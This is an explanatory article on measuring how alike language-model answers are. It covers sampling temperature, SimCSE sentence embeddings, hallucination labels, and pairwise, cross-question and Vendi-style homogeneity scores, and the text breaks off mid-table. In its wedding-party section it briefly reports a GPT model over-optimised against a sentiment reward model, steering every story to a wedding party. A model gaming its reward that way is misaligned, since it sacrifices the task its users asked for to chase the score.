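# Response homogeneity in language models: measuring how alike answers are across questions and within answer categories

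## Which answers are compared, and what counts as alike

Response homogeneity is how similar in meaning a set of answers from language models is. The answers may come from one model or several, and may respond to one question or many. Researchers usually measure it by using a sentence encoder, such as one trained with SimCSE (2021), to turn each answer into a list of numbers. They then score how close the lists are for each pair of answers and average the scores.

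Writers who draft or brainstorm with a model want its answers to differ. For them, high average similarity is a defect because it means the model keeps offering the same idea. People checking a model for errors often ask the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. High similarity is usually a good sign for them, so a homogeneity figure means little unless the reader knows which answers were compared.

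### Why one question can get several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draws are random, the same question can get a different answer each time.

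The temperature setting, *t*, adjusts the token probabilities before each draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule, which raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at *t* = 1, become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at *t* = 0.5, and become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at *t* = 2. As *t* approaches 0, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, so the model almost always picks it.

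A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. It usually makes whole answers more varied too, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a toy language model in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy of the complete text (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is). The same thing happens in a model whose first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, if A leads to a thousand equally likely continuations and B leads to only one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.75 and 0.25. More texts then start with B, which has only one continuation, so the entropy falls from about 9.4 bits to about 8.3.

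A model can also assign such high probabilities to particular tokens that temperature has little effect on its answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes an example from OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model replied nearly every time that there is no one answer to the question, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. At temperature 1.4 the replies barely changed. At 1.9 they still followed the same template before breaking down into nonsense.

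Nobody outside the developer can run this test on some current models. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that requests with a non-default temperature return an error from Opus 4.7 onwards, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. The Opus guide adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. A comparison that includes these models has to use answers generated with the default settings.

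### Vectors, angles and two kinds of likeness

An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers called a sentence embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow, or vector. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths.

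sim(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses this formula to compare a model's hallucinated answer with the training example that caused it. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives "The capital of France is Paris" the vector (3, 4), "Great question! Paris is the capital of France" the vector (4, 3), and a sentence about rinsing rice the vector (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The two Paris sentences score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The first Paris sentence and the rice sentence score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The second Paris sentence, perhaps because of its chattier tone, scores (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 with the rice sentence. The homogeneity of the set is the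 average over the three pairs, about 0.41.

By most standards the two Paris sentences are one answer, and *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) uses almost the same pair as an example of equivalent responses. But answers can also be alike in how they are written. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators first rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a large study of open-ended prompts, found shared ideas as well as shared phrasing. Different models asked for a metaphor about time all wrote that time is a river, and many answers to another prompt used the word "profound" in their opening sentence. Response homogeneity here refers to shared ideas, but a cosine is a single number that doesn't distinguish them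 from shared phrasing.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that answers can be homogeneous only relative to some reference distribution. It reports a typical cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. Sharing a language, a topic and a chatty manner is enough to make the cosine high, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that two answers are "80% alike".

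### Correct, hallucinated, declined

A hallucination is a fluent answer that states something false or made up as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the true date is in autumn.

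An answer category is the label an answer gets after it is checked. Three categories are enough for most purposes: correct, hallucinated and declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, uses four. In its example question, about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a source counts as not attempted.

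AA-Omniscience also defines a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. This rate and the model's accuracy together determine how many answers fall in the hallucinated category. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of all its answers were wrong. In the results stored in November 2026 for the revised benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which leaves few hallucinated answers from that model to compare with one another.

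The labels are less reliable than they appear. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria that studies often conflate. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if any part of it goes beyond the reference answer. Under the factual criterion, it counts as hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. If the reference is just "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one. On 300 answers labelled twice, human annotators agreed strongly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81. The automated methods agreed with the human labels substantially less.

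Labelling answers as correct by their similarity to a reference answer interferes with measuring homogeneity. According to Valjakka and colleagues, one of the criteria Chen and colleagues (2024) use for correctness is a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference answer. Any two answers that meet this criterion must have a cosine similarity above 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 with each other. If correct answers to a question then cluster when measured with the same encoder, part of that clustering comes from the labelling rule.

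### Four comparisons under one name

The simplest method is to ask one model the same question many times and compare its answers. For a factual question, high same-question similarity means that the model answers consistently. Correct answers should agree with each other, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. An open-ended request, such as one for a metaphor or a story, has no single right answer, so high similarity suggests that the model's range is narrow.

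Researchers can also put the same question to several models. If the models agree on a fact, they may all have learned it, or they may share an error. If they agree on a metaphor, a user gains little by switching between them, a possibility that *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) examines. Models can even agree about things that do not exist. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model made up a multiple-choice question about a fictional concept and marked one answer as correct, and other models then tried to answer it. Across 13 models from four families, they chose the marked answer 54% of the time on average.

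Researchers have some choice in what counts as "the same question." *Artificial Hivemind* also reports a test in which 42 models answered 30 queries, each in five wordings, with 20 answers to each wording. Similarity averaged 0.821 among answers to the same wording and 0.781 among answers to different wordings of the same query. Rewording made little difference, so it seems reasonable to treat paraphrases as one question.

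Cross-question similarity compares answers to different questions, such as one about the boiling point of ethanol and one about the author of a novel. These answers should not agree in content, so any similarity should come from the language, the register and perhaps the length. If similarity is well above the level those features explain, the answers depend less on the questions than they should. In a mild example of this, text-davinci-002 answered a question about whether AIs are real with almost the same template it had used for bugs.

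A narrower comparison pairs only answers to different questions that share an answer category, so hallucinated answers are compared with hallucinated ones and correct answers with correct ones. This gives the within-category similarity. A high value among hallucinated answers would suggest that a model's hallucinations have something in common whatever the subject, but the mix of questions could also produce a high value. In the sample that Valjakka and colleagues labelled, each of three question sets supplied about a third of the questions, but 72% of the answers to HotpotQA questions were hallucinated, against about 30% for each of the other sets. HotpotQA therefore accounts for about 55% of the hallucinations. Two hallucinated answers drawn at random would both come from HotpotQA more often than two correct ones would, and they might resemble each other simply because the questions in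 that set do.

### The wedding parties

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, about an extreme case of cross-question collapse. OpenAI staff had accidentally trained a GPT model too heavily to maximize the score from a reward model, a second model that rated text for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the GPT model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there by sensible steps, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding party.

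The story is second-hand, and janus introduces it as "something like this". It includes no counts or similarity scores, and the staff tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. Still, it shows how one kind of collapse can arise. The reward depended on how cheerful the text was and hardly at all on how the story had begun, so the same ending could work for every opening. The wedding-party model would score high for similarity both among repeated answers to one question and across unrelated questions. In text-davinci-002, dissimilar prompts tended to lead to dissimilar stock answers, so it would score high on the first comparison and a good deal lower on the second.

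### The puzzle

Made-up answers are not constrained by a fact, so one would expect them to vary more than correct ones. For example, each person has one right birthday, and Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong ones. Researchers usually assume this difference in variation when they compare repeated answers to one question. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that correct answers cluster around a stable core of meaning while hallucinated ones spread out.

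Invented answers can vary more than correct ones within a question and still vary less across questions. Suppose a model has not learned the birthdays of a thousand obscure people and fills every gap by picking from the same five dates with equal chances. Two of its answers about the same person agree one time in five, whereas two correct answers would always agree. Its answers about two different people also agree one time in five, but their true birthdays agree only about one time in 365. This example shows that the two patterns are compatible. It does not show that real models reuse so few invented answers, or why they would, when a made-up answer can be almost anything and a correct one has to change with every question.

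## How SimCSE turns an answer into a vector

An encoder's training determines which texts get similar vectors, so whether made-up answers to different questions resemble each other depends partly on the encoder. SimCSE is a good encoder to examine because its method is simple and researchers applied it to model answers early on. Gao, Yao and Chen introduced it in *SimCSE* (2021), partly to fix a fault in the vectors that earlier language models produced.

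### Vectors in a narrow cone

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces one vector per token. To get a single vector for a sentence, researchers averaged the token vectors or took the vector of a special marker that BERT puts at the start of every text. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested both methods on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It scored each method by Spearman's correlation, which on the paper's scale is 100 when the cosines rank the pairs exactly as the human ratings do. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, and the start marker's vector scored 29.19. GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, scored 61.32.

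Part of the trouble is that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a condition known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in most of the lower layers and nearly 1 in the last one. Gao and colleagues found that sentence vectors taken straight from BERT are highly anisotropic too.

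Crowding would inflate a homogeneity score. The toy vectors for the two Paris sentences and the rice sentence were (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3), and their cosines of 0.96, 0.28 and 0 averaged 0.41. If the encoder gave every text the same large component, such as (20, 0), the cosines would become 0.999, 0.97 and 0.96, and the average would rise to 0.97. The set would look almost perfectly homogeneous, even though the sentences and the order of the pairs by similarity hadn't changed.

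Reimers and Gurevych got better sentence vectors by training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two copies of the network with identical weights each encoded one sentence, and a small classifier predicted the label from the two vectors and the difference between them. The resulting encoder, Sentence-BERT, scored 74.89 on the same seven tests. It is also faster for comparing many sentences, because it encodes each one only once. It finds the closest pair among 10,000 sentences in about five seconds, whereas BERT, reading each pair together, needs about 50 million runs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at 65 hours.

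### One sentence, two passes

SimCSE trains an encoder with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the vectors of other texts apart. The unsupervised version needs no labels because it pairs each sentence with itself.

Training starts from BERT or RoBERTa, a similar model. The software takes a batch of sentences (64 for the smaller BERT) and runs each one through the encoder twice. Dropout is switched on, which means that the network sets a random 10% of certain internal values to zero on each pass. The random choice, called a dropout mask, differs between the passes, so one sentence gets two slightly different vectors. These two form the positive pair. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives. For sentence *i* the loss, which training tries to make small, is

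ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(**h**ᵢ, **h**ᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ′)/τ) ]

Here **h**ᵢ is the vector from the first pass of sentence *i*, **h**ᵢ′ is the vector from its second pass, sim is the cosine, and log is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all *N* sentences in the batch, including *i* itself, so it contains one positive and *N* − 1 negatives. The constant τ, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.05, is called a temperature because it rescales scores before a softmax, as the sampling temperature does, but it is unrelated to how a chatbot generates its answers. The fraction in brackets is the softmax probability of the correct partner.

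Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.9 and the only negative has a cosine of 0.3. Dividing by 0.05 gives scores of 18 and 6. The fraction is e¹⁸/(e¹⁸ + e⁶), or 0.999994, and the loss is about 0.000006, so there is almost nothing left to learn from this pair. If the negative's cosine is 0.8 instead, its score is 16, the fraction falls to 0.88, and the loss rises to 0.127, which is about 20,000 times larger, even though the positive is still closer.

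With τ = 1 the same two losses would be 0.44 and 0.64. Training would then push the already distant negative away nearly as hard as the one that is too close. When Gao and colleagues tried this value, the score on their development set (rated pairs used for tuning) dropped from 86.2 to 64.0.

The method needs dropout noise that differs between the two passes. On the same development set, the unsupervised version scored 82.5, compared with 71.1 without dropout and 43.6 with the same mask on both passes. In both of those cases the two vectors are identical, so the positive pair has a cosine of 1 whatever the encoder does. Creating the second version by editing the sentence also did worse, scoring 75.9 for deleting one word and 77.4 for swapping in a synonym.

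### Entailment and contradiction

The supervised version replaces the repeated sentence with a different one. It uses natural language inference datasets, in which annotators read a sentence and write one that must be true if the first is (an entailment), one that might be true, and one that is definitely false (a contradiction). For "A man is slicing an onion", the entailment might be "Someone is preparing food" and the contradiction "The man is asleep". The entailment is the positive, and the contradiction goes into the denominator of the loss as a hard negative, a negative that is difficult to tell from the positive because it often shares the topic. The denominator also includes every other entailment and contradiction in the batch.

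Gao and colleagues trained on about 314,000 such triples. The hard negatives raised the development score from 84.9 to 86.2. Entailments also made better positives than paraphrases. The researchers think this is partly because people wrote the entailments from scratch, so the two sentences in a pair share fewer words. Their overlap is 39%, compared with 60% for a set of paired questions from Quora.

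An entailed sentence can leave out details of the original, though. "Someone is preparing food" omits the man, the onion and the knife, but the loss still trains the encoder to give it nearly the same vector as the original. This is probably harmless when comparing captions, but it could matter more for factual answers, where the omitted detail may be the whole answer.

### Alignment and uniformity

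Gao and colleagues judge the vectors by two properties from *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), by Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. In the definitions of both properties, every vector *f*(*x*) has length 1 and E stands for an average.

alignment = E ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)‖², over positive pairs

uniformity = log E exp(−2‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖²), over random pairs

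Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so positive pairs with a cosine of 0.9 give an alignment of 0.2. If all random pairs were perpendicular, uniformity would be −4. An encoder needs both properties, since either is easy to get by giving up the other. For example, an encoder that gave every text the same vector would have a perfect alignment of 0 but the worst possible uniformity, also 0.

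Vectors taken straight from BERT have good alignment but poor uniformity, because they are crowded into the narrow cone. Methods that spread the vectors out after training, such as whitening, improve uniformity but worsen alignment. Unsupervised SimCSE improved uniformity and kept alignment about steady, while alignment got much worse in the versions with no dropout or a fixed dropout mask. Supervised training then improved alignment.

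A short derivation in the paper bears directly on homogeneity scores. When the number of negatives is very large, the loss splits into a part that pulls positives together and a part that pushes everything else apart. For *m* training sentences, the second part is never smaller than

(1/τ*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ **h**ᵢ · **h**ⱼ

Apart from the constant 1/τ, this is the average cosine over all pairs of training sentences, including each sentence paired with itself. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the same kind of average as a homogeneity score. But this average covers only the training sentences, which in the unsupervised version are a million random ones from English Wikipedia. Training doesn't specifically push apart the vectors of chatbot answers, which may share a tone and layout that random Wikipedia sentences don't.

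### What the benchmark scores cover

| Encoder | Further training | Average over seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, averaged | none | 54.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | about 1 million labelled pairs | 74.9 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 1 million Wikipedia sentences | 76.3 |
| SimCSE, supervised | 314,000 triples | 81.6 |
| SimCSE, supervised, from large RoBERTa | 314,000 triples | 83.8 |

These are large gains, and even the version without labels slightly beat Sentence-BERT. The best earlier unsupervised method based on the same BERT model had reached 72.05.

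Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the pairs. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for search, which only requires ranking. But a homogeneity score averages the cosines themselves. In the toy example, adding (20, 0) moved the average from 0.41 to 0.97 without changing the order of the pairs, so both encoders would have scored the same on the benchmark. A high score in the table is therefore good evidence only that SimCSE correctly ranks pairs of sentences by how close they are in meaning.

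### From sentences to long answers

SimCSE was trained and tested on sentences. A chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs long, and a few things can go wrong when SimCSE turns it into a vector.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or about 400 English words, so software has to truncate or split a longer answer. If it truncates the answer, the measurement covers only the opening, and two answers that begin with the same general remarks and then disagree will look more alike than they are.

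Pooling turns the many token vectors into one. SimCSE uses the vector of the start marker, while Sentence-BERT averages the token vectors by default. The choice hardly matters on sentences. Gao and colleagues tried four variants with the supervised version of SimCSE, and the scores ranged from 85.8 to 86.2. On long answers, averaging can hide a small difference. Suppose that each word had a fixed vector of length 1, perpendicular to every other word's vector. Two six-word answers that differ in one word would have a cosine of 5/6, or 0.83. Two 100-word answers that differ in one word would have a cosine of 0.99, even if that word is the year the question asked for. Real token vectors depend on their context, so the actual numbers will differ. The start marker has the same problem in some form, because it also has to fit the whole answer into a vector of fixed size.

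An encoder's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it compares. Reimers and Gurevych tested Sentence-BERT on 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The correlation with human ratings was 74 when the training data included all three topics, but 51 when the encoder was trained on two topics and tested on the third. For a BERT model that read both arguments together, the correlation fell only to 57. The test used Sentence-BERT rather than SimCSE, and debate posts rather than chatbot answers, but it suggests that an encoder can lose much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar subject. This matters for a study of cross-question similarity, which covers many subjects by design.

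### Looking for "I'm not sure"

One of the first uses of SimCSE on model answers avoided the length problem by cutting answers into small pieces. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models admit uncertainty when a question has no known answer. They collected a dataset called SelfAware, with 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, and 2,337 answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses the unanswerable questions to measure how often models decline to answer.

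To avoid reading every answer by hand, Yin and colleagues wrote 16 reference sentences, including "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate" and "I'm not sure". They slid a window of length 5 (presumably words) along each answer and used SimCSE to compare the resulting chunks with the references. If any chunk had a similarity above 0.75 with any reference, they counted the answer as uncertain. Longer answers have more chances of being wrongly counted as uncertain because they involve more comparisons. A hundred-word answer has 96 windows if the window moves one word at a time, which makes 1,536 comparisons.

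The researchers chose the 0.75 threshold by checking 100 answers from text-davinci-002 by hand. At that threshold, every answer the method flagged was uncertain, and it found 85% of the uncertain answers. At 0.80 it found 80%, again with no false alarms. At 0.70 it found 90%, but about a tenth of the answers it flagged were not uncertain. The share found changes in steps of five percentage points, which suggests that only about 20 of the 100 answers were uncertain. If so, the only advantage of 0.75 over 0.80 was that it found one more uncertain answer.

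Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) kept the same threshold in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. They used 5,200 school maths problems, half of them unanswerable. One unanswerable problem says that Jack received "some" emails in the morning and then asks for an exact comparison with the rest of the day. They lengthened the window to 6 and used 24 reference sentences, including "We are not given enough information". Some models responded to a missing number with a formula such as *x*/2 instead of saying that information was missing, so they added a rule that counts formulas as a sign of uncertainty. On 520 problems and five models, agreement with human judges (kappa) ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 with similarity alone and from 0.76 to 0.89 with the added rule.

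This method relies on a couple of dozen stock sentences, so it only works if models decline in much the same words whatever the question is about. These two studies are therefore indirect evidence that declined answers are very similar to each other. Some of this similarity comes from the prompts. In one of their setups, Yin and colleagues told the models that "The answer is unknown" was an appropriate reply, and that is also the first sentence on their reference list. But Sun and colleagues compared the method with human judges on answers to prompts that contained only the question, and it still worked fairly well. Neither study compared hallucinated answers with each other.

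### Reviews, and the encoders that came later

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) propose a diversity measure that works with any similarity function, including SimCSE. They used SimCSE only in an appendix, on human-written text (sentences from different genres and Amazon product reviews). In their one experiment on generated text, they compared image captions by their overlap in short word sequences instead.

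In samples of 500 reviews, the five-star reviews had the most varied wording but the lowest diversity according to SimCSE. The three-star reviews had the highest SimCSE diversity. Friedman and Dieng suggest that SimCSE gives high similarity scores to sentences that share a strong sentiment. Chatbots are often cheerful, so if this is right, a set of uniformly cheerful answers could look homogeneous even when the answers are about different things.

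More recent studies of homogeneity use newer and mostly larger encoders. *Artificial Hivemind* used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used the same encoder and repeated the analysis with Google DeepMind's embeddinggemma-300m. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as its main encoder, with two others as checks. The latter two papers, both from 2026, report that their findings, such as how many clusters a set of metaphors forms, held up when they switched encoders, though the cosines may still have differed.

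Cosines from different encoders probably aren't comparable. Each encoder has its own training texts, definition of a positive pair and τ, and the usual benchmarks score only how it ranks pairs, not how high its cosines are. When Gao and colleagues plotted the cosines that several encoders gave to the same rated sentence pairs, SimCSE's were more spread out than those of BERT or Sentence-BERT. The level can also shift between layers of the same model, so Ethayarajh calculated a separate baseline for each layer and subtracted it. In Ethayarajh's example, a cosine of 0.95 indicates near-identity if random pairs average 0, but unusual dissimilarity if they average 0.99.

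Different encoders sometimes give unrelated answers similar cosines. The median is about 0.11 with text-embedding-3-small in one of the 2026 papers, and the mean is about 0.105 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the other. But the two papers used different answers, so these figures can't show that the encoders would score the same pair similarly. Agreement on unrelated answers is also weak evidence of agreement at the upper end of the scale, where most thresholds are. A cut-off like 0.75 needs checking against human labels again whenever the encoder changes. Even the name "SimCSE" doesn't identify a single encoder, since it covers supervised and unsupervised versions built on several base models.

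## From pairs of answers to a homogeneity score

Once an encoder has turned every answer into a vector, the homogeneity score is the average similarity over pairs of answers. The important choice is which pairs to include, because two sensible choices can give very different scores for the same answers.

### The calculation

1. Choose the questions.
2. Sample several answers to each one, with the same settings for every model.
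3. Turn each answer into a vector with the encoder.
4. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. The cosine of two vectors is then just the sum of the products of their entries.
5. Choose which pairs of answers to compare.
6. Average the cosines of those pairs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed these steps with 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3. For most of their 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Some versions write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers encoded only the final answer. They averaged the similarities of the 120 pairs of answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a distance.

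Let *Q* be the number of questions, *K* the number of answers to each, and **e**ᵣᵢ the unit vector for answer *i* to question *r*.

same-question similarity = mean of **e**ᵣᵢ · **e**ᵣⱼ, over all *r* and all *i* < *j*

cross-question similarity = mean of **e**ᵣᵢ · **e**ₛⱼ, over all *r* < *s* and all *i*, *j*

within-category similarity = mean of **e**ᵣᵢ · **e**ₛⱼ, over all *r* < *s* and all *i*, *j* where both answers have the label in question

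Within-category similarity can give some questions more weight than others. If a model hallucinates in ten of its answers to one question and in one of its answers to another, the first question's hallucinated answers enter ten times as many pairs as the second's. Researchers can avoid this by first averaging similarity within each pair of questions, or by using a single answer per question.

### A shortcut through the mean

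Eight thousand answers (500 prompts with 16 answers each) form almost 32 million pairs. Fortunately, nobody has to list them. Let **m** be the mean of *n* vectors of length 1. Their sum is *n***m**, which has squared length *n*²‖**m**‖². Multiplying out that square gives each vector times itself, which contributes *n* in total, plus every pair counted twice. Writing *c* for the average pairwise cosine,

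*n*²‖**m**‖² = *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*

and therefore

*c* = (*n*‖**m**‖² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

We can check this with the two Paris sentences and the rice sentence from earlier. Scaled to length 1, their vectors are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The mean of these vectors is about (0.73, 0.27), and its squared length is 0.609. The score is then (3 × 0.609 − 1)/2 = 0.41, as before.

Applying the formula to the answers to one question gives the similarity for that question. For two different questions *r* and *s*, the average cosine between their answers is **m**ᵣ · **m**ₛ, where **m**ᵣ and **m**ₛ are the mean vectors of the answers to each question. The 500 question means are therefore enough to calculate cross-question similarity.

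### Six answers to three questions

Three questions with two answers each give six answers, which form 15 pairs. Of these, 3 pairs join answers to the same question and 12 join answers to different questions. If every same-question pair has a cosine of 0.8 and every cross-question pair has a cosine of 0.1, the overall mean is (3 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.1)/15 = 0.24.

Suppose the model starts answering all three questions in much the same way, and the cross-question cosines rise to 0.5. The overall mean rises to (3 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.5)/15 = 0.56. Same-question similarity is still 0.8, so a study that only compares repeated answers to each question would miss the change.

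The overall mean reflects the change, but it's hard to interpret because it also depends on the number of questions and the number of answers to each. Same-question pairs make up (*K* − 1)/(*QK* − 1) of all pairs, which is 20% here. With 20 answers to each of the three questions, the share would be 32%, and the overall mean in the first scenario would be 0.33 instead of 0.24, even though the model was the same. With 500 prompts and 16 answers each, the share is only 0.2%, so the overall mean is almost equal to cross-question similarity. It is better to report same-question and cross-question similarity separately.

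### Spread within and between questions

The quantity 1 − ‖**m**‖² is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean, which makes it a measure of total spread. When every question has the same number of answers, it splits exactly into two parts:

1 − ‖**m**‖² = mean of (1 − ‖**m**ᵣ‖²) + mean of ‖**m**ᵣ − **m**‖²

The first term after the equals sign is the spread within questions, and the last term is the spread between them. In the six-answer example, the spread within questions is 0.10 in both scenarios. The spread between questions falls from 0.53 to 0.27, which accounts for the whole drop in total spread from 0.63 to 0.37.

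A small number of answers per question distorts this split, because question means differ by chance. Even if the questions had no effect on the answers, about half the total spread would appear to lie between questions in a set of many questions with two answers each. With 16 answers each, the share would be about a sixteenth. Same-question and cross-question similarity don't have this problem, because they would be equal on average if the questions had no effect.

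Ecologists call total spread Rao's quadratic entropy, here with 1 minus the cosine as the measure of difference. It averages over all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself, so it is lower than the average distance between different answers. For *K* answers, the average cosine between different answers is 1 − spread × *K*/(*K* − 1). For the two answers to one question above, this gives 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.8.

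The groups in the split can be models instead of questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* measures spread within each model, between models, and in the pooled answers, and uses two forests of 50 species to explain why all three are needed. Every plot in the first forest contains all 50 species, while each plot in the second contains a single species that differs from plot to plot. The pooled trees are equally diverse in both. Likewise, a pool of answers can be varied because each model gives varied answers, or because the models differ from one another even though each repeats itself. In the second case, someone who uses only one of the models would get repetitive answers.

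The split is exact only with the raw group means. The same paper's plots rescale each model's mean to length 1 before measuring the spread between models, so the parts add up to about 0.375 instead of the pooled value of 0.341.

### Counting instead of averaging

An average can hide how the cosines are distributed. Suppose every pair in a set of four answers has a cosine of 0.6. In a second set, three answers express one idea and have cosines of 0.9 with each other, while the fourth has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them. Both sets average 0.6, but no pair in the first exceeds 0.8, while half the pairs in the second do. The share of pairs above a threshold is therefore useful for finding near-repeats, but it misses changes that don't cross the threshold. In the six-answer example, the share above 0.7 is 20% in both scenarios because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 stays below 0.7.

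Another approach is to sort the answers into clusters, by an algorithm or by reading them, and count the clusters. A plain count gives a cluster with one answer the same weight as a cluster with hundreds, so researchers often use an effective number. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*,

effective number of clusters = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

Two equal clusters give 2. One cluster with 88% of the answers and twelve with 1% each give 1.9, although a reader would probably describe the two sets differently. Reporting the largest cluster's share as well helps distinguish them. The formula 1/Σ *p*ₖ² gives small clusters less weight, so the equal clusters still give 2 but the lopsided set gives 1.3. Both formulas belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the whole family to items that are partly similar.

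The original Vendi Score, from Friedman and Dieng, does this without sorting answers into clusters. It divides every entry in the *n*-by-*n* table of cosines by *n*. The eigenvalues λₖ of the resulting table add up to 1 and show how the vectors are divided among perpendicular directions.

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λₖ log λₖ)

The Vendi Score is 1 when all the vectors are the same and *n* when they are all perpendicular. Friedman and Dieng show its advantage over average dissimilarity using equal-sized groups of items, where the groups have nothing in common with each other. Going from two groups to four doubles the Vendi Score but raises average dissimilarity only from 0.5 to 0.75. Going to eight doubles the Vendi Score again but raises average dissimilarity only to 0.875, so the average becomes less sensitive as variety increases.

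The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of answers, so comparisons should use the same number of answers. With 16 answers per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues found average Vendi Scores ranging from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the most collapsed versions. They also computed the average cosine distance, but they note that both measures use the same cosines, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

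### When the scores disagree

Effective rank uses the same entropy formula as the Vendi Score, but first subtracts the overall mean from every vector. It then rescales the eigenvalues to add up to 1, so it measures how many directions the answers vary in, not how much they vary. If every answer moved halfway towards the mean, effective rank would stay the same.

The six-answer example shows what can happen as a result.

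| Score | Cross-question cosine 0.1 | Cross-question cosine 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-question similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall mean cosine | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Share of pairs above 0.7 | 20% | 20% |
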